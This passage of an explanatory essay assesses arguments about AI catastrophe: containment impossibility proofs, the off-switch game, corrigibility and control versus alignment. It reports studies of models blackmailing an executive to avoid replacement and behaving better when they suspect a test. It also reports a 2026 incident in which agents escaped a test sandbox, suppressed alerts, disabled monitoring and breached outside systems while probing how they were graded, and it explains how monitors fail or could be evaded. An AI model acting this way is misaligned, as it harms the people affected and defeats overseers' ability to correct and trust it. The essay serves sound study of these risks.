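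The analogy is partly right, but it compares two different tasks. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, while one that searches for the picture a face detector scores highest can end up with a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. A machine that acted on its idea of our values might behave like either program. It would be safer if it did the sort of thing that decent people usually do, and more dangerous if it searched every possible future for the one that scored best. Small errors in its idea of our values matter most in that search, because the search tends to find the places where the idea is wrong. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

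Her last point about goals is that takeover makes sense mainly for a machine that cares about the distant future. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game should not spend that time building up resources to play better later. Few customers plan a hundred years ahead, so a slow campaign for world power is less likely. This does not rule out serious harm within a few hours, if harm is the quickest way to finish the job.

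### Blackmail in the laboratory

Experiments have shown for years that AI systems can learn something other than what their developers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded when it could see no dry ones. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

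Thorstad argues that these were very simple systems and that modern language models understand instructions far better. He tested this with an example of Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can try out treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that aim. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do when it is carrying out a task and has something to gain.

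*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model was given a goal and managed email for a fictional firm. It learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Directly instructing the models not to do such things made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

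The scenario was artificial, in that Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, and the company said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it concluded the situation was real, and about 7 per cent when it concluded it was in a test. That gap is worrying if it means the model behaves better when it thinks people are checking, but a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acts.

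*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have invented a name for the swan, or just named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that he mostly copied his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers in both fields have been too quick to see human traits, have relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and have lacked a strong theory to test. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute and want research on scheming to continue, but more rigorously.

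Anthropic's rates are more than anecdotes, because other researchers can repeat the trials and count the results. But a rate of 96 per cent in a scenario built to tempt the model is almost no evidence of how often models would do this in an ordinary office. The criticism about theory also applies, since at least two explanations fit the result. The model may have reasoned that it could not achieve its goal if somebody replaced it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or it may have recognised the secret affair and the deadline as the beginning of a thriller, and continued the story as a human author would.

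Anthropic varied the scenario and found that a threat of replacement could be enough to cause bad behaviour even without a conflict over goals. Imitation of thrillers explains this at least as well as goal protection does, because human characters try to stay alive even when survival serves no further purpose. If the model was imitating them, LeCun and Pinker were right that intelligence does not create the drive to survive, but a machine can still learn it from us. The executive would be blackmailed either way, but developers would need different remedies. They could weaken a habit of imitation by changing the text and tasks used to train the model. If the model was protecting its goal, the problem could return with almost any other goal they gave it.

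## Is it provably impossible to keep a strong AI safe?

Nobody has proved that people can't keep a strong AI safe. Computer scientists have proved that no program can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether it will do harm, but this doesn't rule out building particular machines that can be checked. Some pessimists make the much stronger claim that no safety measure could contain a superintelligence. If they are right, premise 5 of the risk argument, that people will fail to stop the machine, is true whatever anyone does. Research on AI safety then looks futile, and the only remedy is not to build such a machine.

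### A harm detector and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a detector that reads any program and its input and reports whether running it would harm people. A control system could then run the harmless programs and block the rest. They use the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, to show that no such detector can exist.

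Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem for every case. If such a solver existed, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the solver to check whether that program would halt if given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, so the solver cannot exist.

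Alfonseca and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm detector exists.
2. Take any program, P, and write a new program that first runs P, sealed off so that P itself can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when P halts, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. So the detector's verdict on the new program also reveals whether P halts.
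5. P could have been any program, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To classify the new program correctly, the detector would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

The general form of this result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. No program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem a little loosely, as if it covered every property of a program. It doesn't cover properties of how a program is written,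 such as its number of lines, which a program can count.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a detector that is right about every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that engineers deal with particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an operating system does what its specification requires. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

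One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since supported this reply. A "busy beaver" is a simple computer that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols before halting as any machine of its size can. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether the record holder with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 other five-state machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that it was.

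A checker can also be safe without being perfect. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe will reject many harmless programs, so it doesn't solve the halting problem, but it will never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that in practice the best case is an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", but a cautious checker's errors can all be false alarms. In their 2016 draft they claimed that containment itself was impossible, while in the published abstract they claim this only of "total containment".

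The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to phone software, and Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles. People use their phones anyway, but Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might not be safe in this practical sense. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from what such a machine could do, not from the theorem.

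The argument for applying the theorem to superintelligence rests on the assumption that such a machine must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, yet people mostly choose what to do for reasons that others can understand.

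### Why trained networks are harder to check

These replies are less reassuring about the AI systems that companies build. Engineers wrote the verified operating system so that they could prove things about it, and they had an exact description of what it should do. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody designed them to be readable. Nobody has an exact description of what it means not to harm people. A proof shows only that a program matches its description, so a program could pass and still carry out a harmful plan that the description failed to rule out.

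A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so each of those calculations always halts. Verifying that the model is safe is difficult mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and because whether an output is harmful depends on what people do with it. A checker that rejected whatever it couldn't verify would therefore reject every leading model, which would keep people safe but would in effect be a ban.

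CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary programs has also become less practical, because much of the value of today's agents lies in writing and running software. Developers can limit how long each program runs and what it can reach, but an agent may look for ways around these limits. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when it is mathematically possible to predict them.

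### Yampolskiy's three claims

Yampolskiy, who also surveyed the sceptics' objections, makes the much wider claim that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. He argues for each part separately, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

He argues that a complete explanation of how a huge network reached a decision would be too long for anyone to understand, while one short enough to understand would leave things out. This is true of most complicated things, and incomplete explanations can still be useful. A doctor can explain a fever without tracing every molecule. But a short explanation might leave out the one thing that mattered, such as a hidden goal, so incomplete explanations are more reliable when the machine isn't trying to deceive anyone.

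*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that no person could predict every decision of a superintelligence. Someone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is more intelligent. This is a fair argument against predicting each step. But an amateur who can't predict a chess program's next move can still predict that the move will be legal and that the program will win. To keep a machine safe, people need predictions of this kind, about what it will never do.

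In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that people can't have both safety and control. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because a workout would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that if people stay in charge, some of them will give dangerous orders, and if the machine takes charge, they have lost control.

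The car example shows a trade-off but hardly an impossibility, because the car can both obey and protect its passenger by pulling over at a safe place. Yampolskiy also offers a short proof about explicit control. A machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but a machine that responds to a paradoxical order with an error message doesn't endanger anyone.

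He also reprints another writer's "theorem" that nobody can control all advanced AI at once. Even if one system were proved safe, someone could copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result. This is a good reason to doubt that one safe system would make the world safe, particularly when companies publish their models for anyone to download. But it doesn't prove that people will do this or that others couldn't stop them, and it starts from the assumption that the original system was safe.

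Much of the rest is opinion and analogy, such as the remark that people control tigers because they are smarter than tigers. Yampolskiy notes that neither side has been very rigorous. He also writes that nobody knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, although he says in his introduction that he will show it is not.

Yudkowsky had already objected to such claims, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". His objection is good, despite his later pessimism. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, adds that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved.

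Yampolskiy's most defensible claim is that AI can become safer but never 100 per cent safe. He thinks this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every year would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 per cent, even though the risk never fell to zero. So the claim doesn't make safety research futile, because research could determine how fast the risk falls.

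Those who want a ban don't need an impossibility proof. They could argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, just as a city can refuse to open an untested bridge without proving that it will collapse. Christiano thinks a proof would still be useful, because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

### The off-switch game

Other pessimists expect a capable machine to resist being turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) tests this idea in a simple model. A machine is considering an action and tries to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what the person wants. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

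Suppose the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, while a less reliable judge makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
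| Defers to a judge who errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e |

A machine that defers to a person leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the machine thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. If the person sometimes errs, deferring is still the best choice as long as the error rate is below about 43 per cent.

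However, if a machine is certain the action is worth +10, the expected value is 10 for acting and 10 × (1 − e) for deferring, so it will prefer not to defer if there is any chance that the judge will err. Even without complete certainty, the machine in this example stops deferring to a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time once it is more than about 97.4 per cent sure that the action is good.

Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine that wrongly thinks it understands what people want would ignore adults too. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use. The model also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from the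 person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

Later work has made the model more general, but it still depends on the machine being uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and describes some of the original assumptions as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) again finds that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

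### Machines that accept correction

Corrigibility is the willingness of a machine to let people correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, set out what this would take for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to stop people from pressing it
- not press the button itself or cause others to press it
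- build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

They doubt that uncertainty is enough to keep a machine safe. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate which drugs work best, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off. The machine would be unsure about the facts, but it would have no doubt about the programmers' mistaken rule for turning those facts into goals.

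The obvious alternative is to reward the machine for shutting down. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10, shutting down when someone presses the button is worth c, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing it. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 5 + c/2. By giving up 1, it could make sure nobody presses the button and get 9, or make sure somebody does and get c − 1. It will prevent the press if c is below 8 and cause one if c is above 12. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of this. Setting the reward too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because a machine that couldn't reach its own button might do something terrible to get the programmers to press it.

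*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a machine the final goal of shutting down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. The paper argues that the danger of such a machine manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought.

With c at exactly 10, the machine in the example has nothing to gain by interfering. Soares and colleagues discuss how to keep a machine indifferent in this way, but an indifferent machine also has no reason of its own to repair a broken button. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they described the problem as "wide-open". Their failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

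The philosopher Elliott Thornley came closer to a general proof in 2024. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley starts from six assumptions about how an agent chooses. One is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that meets all six will reliably prevent the button from being pressed whenever it expects a better result from staying on.

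Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate how people might keep a machine from resisting shutdown. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it drops it when told to. It would rather eat the thing, but its preference seems to change once its owner has asked. A machine might similarly prefer to finish its task unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad adds that to support the fear of extinction, the arguments would have to show that machines resist shutdown when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also interfere with many of the goals a machine might have, so the machine could have its own reasons to accept shutdown then. He also warns that existing technical solutions make machines considerably less useful.

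A recent theoretical advance combines an impossibility result with a way round it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward, however well chosen, can make a machine meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment. He therefore gives the machine five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. keeping the off switch working
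3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The weights are so unequal that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. Suppose the machine in the off-switch game gets 100 points for deferring and loses 100 for acting on its own. The machine that was certain of +10 would now score at least 100 by deferring and −90 by acting, so it would defer even to a poor judge. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and the machine's planning.

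Nayebi extends the proof to many successive decisions, but only if the safety margin at each step outweighs everything the machine could gain at later steps. The theorem's inequalities allow this only if the machine gives each step less than a tenth of the weight of the one before. A machine that discounted the future so heavily could hardly plan a research project, so the guarantee doesn't cover the machines that people fear most. Developers would also have to measure honesty and side effects accurately. Nayebi says that present methods can do this over the length of a chat but would need much more development for agents that run for hours.

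Nayebi shows that a machine can be corrigible and still do harm, for instance if the person in charge makes bad decisions. This is the reasonable part of Yampolskiy's complaint about human control.

Nayebi also uses the halting problem to prove that nobody can determine, for every machine an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules. But he finds that a checker can efficiently test whether a machine will break the rules within a limited number of steps. So checking would have to continue for as long as the machine runs, as it does for aircraft.

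## Is keeping control an ordinary engineering problem?

Keeping today's AI agents under control is mostly an ordinary engineering problem, and in 2026 the leading companies failed at it. It is much less clear that the same engineering would control a machine that plans better than the people guarding it. Optimists give three reasons for confidence: developers can look inside a network and change it, they can surround it with safeguards that work whatever its goals are, and people will have many chances to stop before a machine becomes dangerous. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were an unplanned test of all three.

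### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got past the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

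Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

### Looking inside the network

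Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who also attacked the counting argument about hidden goals, argued for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They call a neural network a "white box" because its developers can read and change every number in it, choose everything it learns from, and repeat the same experiment on it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pope and Belrose also think a network would find it hard to keep a secret plot. Training adjusts the whole network towards whatever improves its performance, so it should gradually repurpose any circuitry that serves only the plot.

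Pope and Belrose put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reports this figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic.

Developers do have some of these advantages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic had to rewind the training of its Mythos model after a bad alignment mistake, which no parent can do with a bad upbringing. He also quotes OpenAI's description of the monitoring system it introduced after the July break-in. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which no employer can do with a worker's brain, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

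But *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that researchers can read a network's numbers without understanding them, and that research into what networks are doing inside is slow. Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers can also be fooled by "interpretability illusions", which are plausible but misleading explanations of how a network works. Even if researchers eventually understand networks, they need to do so before somebody builds a dangerous one.

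Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Another reply, made in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, is that this produces systems whose answers people approve of, but people might not approve of the systems themselves. A schemer could earn the same approval as an honest system.

The argument about secret plots works only if misbehaviour makes a model worse at its tasks. At Hugging Face, the agents misbehaved because they were trying to do well on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concludes that the company's models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If such a strategy raises a model's score during training, training will strengthen it.

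Inspecting the network can make this problem worse. Suppose a model cheats in 100 out of 1,000 training attempts, and a detector catches 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90 and train on the rest, only undetected cheating earns a reward, so the model learns to cheat in ways the detector misses. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked OpenAI whether its new system would have this effect. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful but still had many details to work out. Developers can avoid this effect by using the detector only to alert them to cheating, but they then need another way to correct it.

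### Safeguards without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI system without first getting its goals right. They distinguish alignment, which changes the system itself, from control, which works from outside it. A bank, for example, guards against dishonesty by limiting what each cashier can do, requiring a second signature on large payments and auditing the books. In their 2025 essay, they recommended similar measures for AI, such as audits, monitoring, giving a system only the access it needs, and circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

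Safeguards of this kind work best in layers. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets through. Independence is a reasonable assumption for metal fatigue and tired pilots, but a poor one for an adversary that plans, because it can look for an action that all three layers miss. It can also keep trying. With a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, it would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 2,000 attempts.

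This calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If half of them set off an alarm and people stopped the system at the first alarm, its chance of ever getting through would be about 0.2 per cent. Both mediocre and good safeguards can therefore succeed or fail depending on whether somebody responds to the alarm. OpenAI's teams noticed misaligned activity by agents in late May, weeks before the break-in, but failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*.

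Banks and computer networks have always had to defend against thieves and spies, so critics go too far if they say that nobody has ever designed safeguards against a planner. But those defenders were roughly as intelligent as the attackers, and they were mostly trying to keep strangers out. An AI company has to contain a system that it has let in and given tools to, and a strong AI may plan better than its guards.

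There are early signs of this difficulty. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites two of OpenAI's own reports in a lawsuit against the company. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. So far these look like ordinary bugs that engineers can fix once they know about them, but a machine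 that was better than the engineers at finding bugs could use them before the engineers knew they existed.

After the summer, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in AI as Normal Technology that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also paid too little attention to what could go wrong while developers were still building and testing a system. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as hacking, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

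They still believe that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they don't consider control a solved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies govern themselves. This position is less comfortable than their earlier one, which relied heavily on slow adoption.

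### Misaligned or badly guarded?

Many people in computer security blamed the incident on OpenAI's failure to take precautions that any competent company would take, and did not see the hack as a technical milestone. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said his firm's agents had already produced similar results without the latest models, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

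Bonta shares this view. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, he asks a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from risky practices. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence against a charge of negligence, because several companies can be negligent at once. But if OpenAI is right, the problem isn't limited to one company's models or security.

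Security specialists also disagree about whether a remedy is available. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that laboratories and government evaluators need ways to contain an escaping AI, monitor it and warn the organisations it affects, but that "none exist today".

People who worry about alignment draw a different lesson. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security issue but later came to see misaligned behaviour as the cause. Mowshowitz concedes that monitoring alone could have prevented the break-in. But he regards monitoring and security as backups for when alignment fails, and he expects better models to get past them eventually. He quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says monitoring fails because the software sometimes goes down and because people who see too many false alarms stop looking. Roon also raises the more exotic possibility that monitoring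 AIs might collude with the ones they watch, but still calls monitoring highly effective with today's models.

The newsletter Interconnects is more cautious about both explanations. It argues that nobody can understand such incidents without the exact instructions the models received and the details of their training, including whether anyone had told them not to hack. These details matter because OpenAI was deliberately testing whether the models could hack, and a model that pursues a hacking task too aggressively has a different fault from one that knows the limits and ignores them. OpenAI says the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks, but outsiders would need to see the instructions to judge how clear the limits were.

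On the available evidence, the incident was both an alignment failure and a security failure, since either a well-aligned model or a well-guarded environment would have prevented it. It is harder to say which failure companies should put more effort into preventing. Narayanan and Kapoor think extra money for control would achieve more than extra money for alignment. They have a strong case for today's systems, since even their critic Mowshowitz accepts that better monitoring would have been enough in this case.

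The case is weaker for future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that dangerous behaviour will become apparent gradually, and they cite the summer's events as support. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, which is some evidence that danger increases gradually. But the record leaves out incidents that nobody discovered, including any by agents that hid their tracks well. OpenAI learned of many of the other incidents only when it reviewed its models' past activity after July.

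### Chances to stop

The remaining argument for optimism doesn't depend on any particular technology. Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is simple: "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema magazine in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people until they had built a fully automated economy, and that people could reconsider at many points along the way. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he too saw AI as an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of its use by malicious people.

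Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into a single argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. They would decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to leave it running once it seemed dangerous.
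3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

They think checkpoints are nearly useless once somebody has built a superintelligence. Such a machine could earn money on financial markets, persuade people with its messages, and hack into weapons systems. It could keep backups of itself in many places. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would hurt everyone.

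Most of this reply is true by definition, because it assumes a superintelligence that already has the powers described in premise 2 of the risk argument. That assumption is a weakness. If AI improves gradually, people will first have to deal with systems that are dangerous but much less capable, and they may be able to switch those off.

The Hugging Face incident supports each side on a different point. The agents were far from superintelligent, yet they broke into Hugging Face's systems without being given access. This should worry people who rely on deciding what an AI may access. But Schmidt was right that people would turn the computers off. OpenAI quickly halted the models once it learned of the hack, but that was after the break-in had happened.

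Swoboda and colleagues see more hope in people deciding not to build a superintelligence at all. For this to work, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it has to hold back. AI models have often developed abilities that their makers did not predict, so the first condition may fail. The second is hard to meet even if most developers are responsible. If ten companies could each build a superintelligence and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all ten would decline is only about 35 per cent. Competition makes this worse, because each company has less reason to hold back if it expects a rival to go ahead.

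Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that people could stop a dangerous machine, while premise 5 of the risk argument is that they won't. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

### The pauses of 2026

Three years later, in August, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release. Axios reported that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, along with much of its work on hacking and on Astra, its next major model. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it wanted time to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*,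 and began releasing Astra the following week.

The safeguards OpenAI introduced required a lot of extra computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. It aims to have its system issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

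In September another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, barred them from the internet and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. According to The Straits Times, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

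Anthropic paused for a different reason. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safeguards, though it continued its smaller research projects.

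These decisions count against the pessimists' claim that companies in a race will never slow down. Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous machine seems less naive when a company has shelved a finished model because the model didn't stay within its limits. But the pauses lasted weeks, each company decided for itself when to resume, and none of the pauses required competitors to stop.

Self-interest could explain much of what OpenAI did. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI was avoiding the security problems and lawsuits that come from training models that hack their way out of tests. If he is right, companies will adopt known safeguards when they expect to be harmed by going without them. They have less reason to do so when most of the harm would fall on other people. This is a good argument for the liability that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

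The companies now doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei wants Congress to require audits and to let regulators block the release of models that are too dangerous. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, and warn that without common rules a cautious company will lose to a reckless one. UA.News notes that their proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

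Outsiders may also be able to check more of companies' claims about their safeguards. In November OpenAI agreed to give four groups, including METR, access to internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One group, Apollo Research, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading technology companies signed in September.

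Engineers have made aircraft and power stations safer largely by learning from accidents, and OpenAI did the same after July. This approach can work for strong AI if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, early failures are small and people notice them in time. But Swoboda and colleagues fear that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence.

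## Does the warning draw attention from more urgent harms?

Hearing that AI could destroy humanity doesn't seem to make people worry less about its current harms, such as job losses, biased decisions and fake images. The warning's effect on budgets and laws is less clear. Critics often add that the warning serves the companies that voice it, that it comes from a suspect ideology, and that it leads to bad policy. Any of these four complaints could be true without the others. None would refute a premise of the risk argument, but they affect how far to trust those who give the warning and how governments should respond.

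### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of Nature asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Swoboda and colleagues, whose paper came out in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in March 2026, turned such complaints into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards future dangers, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
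2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

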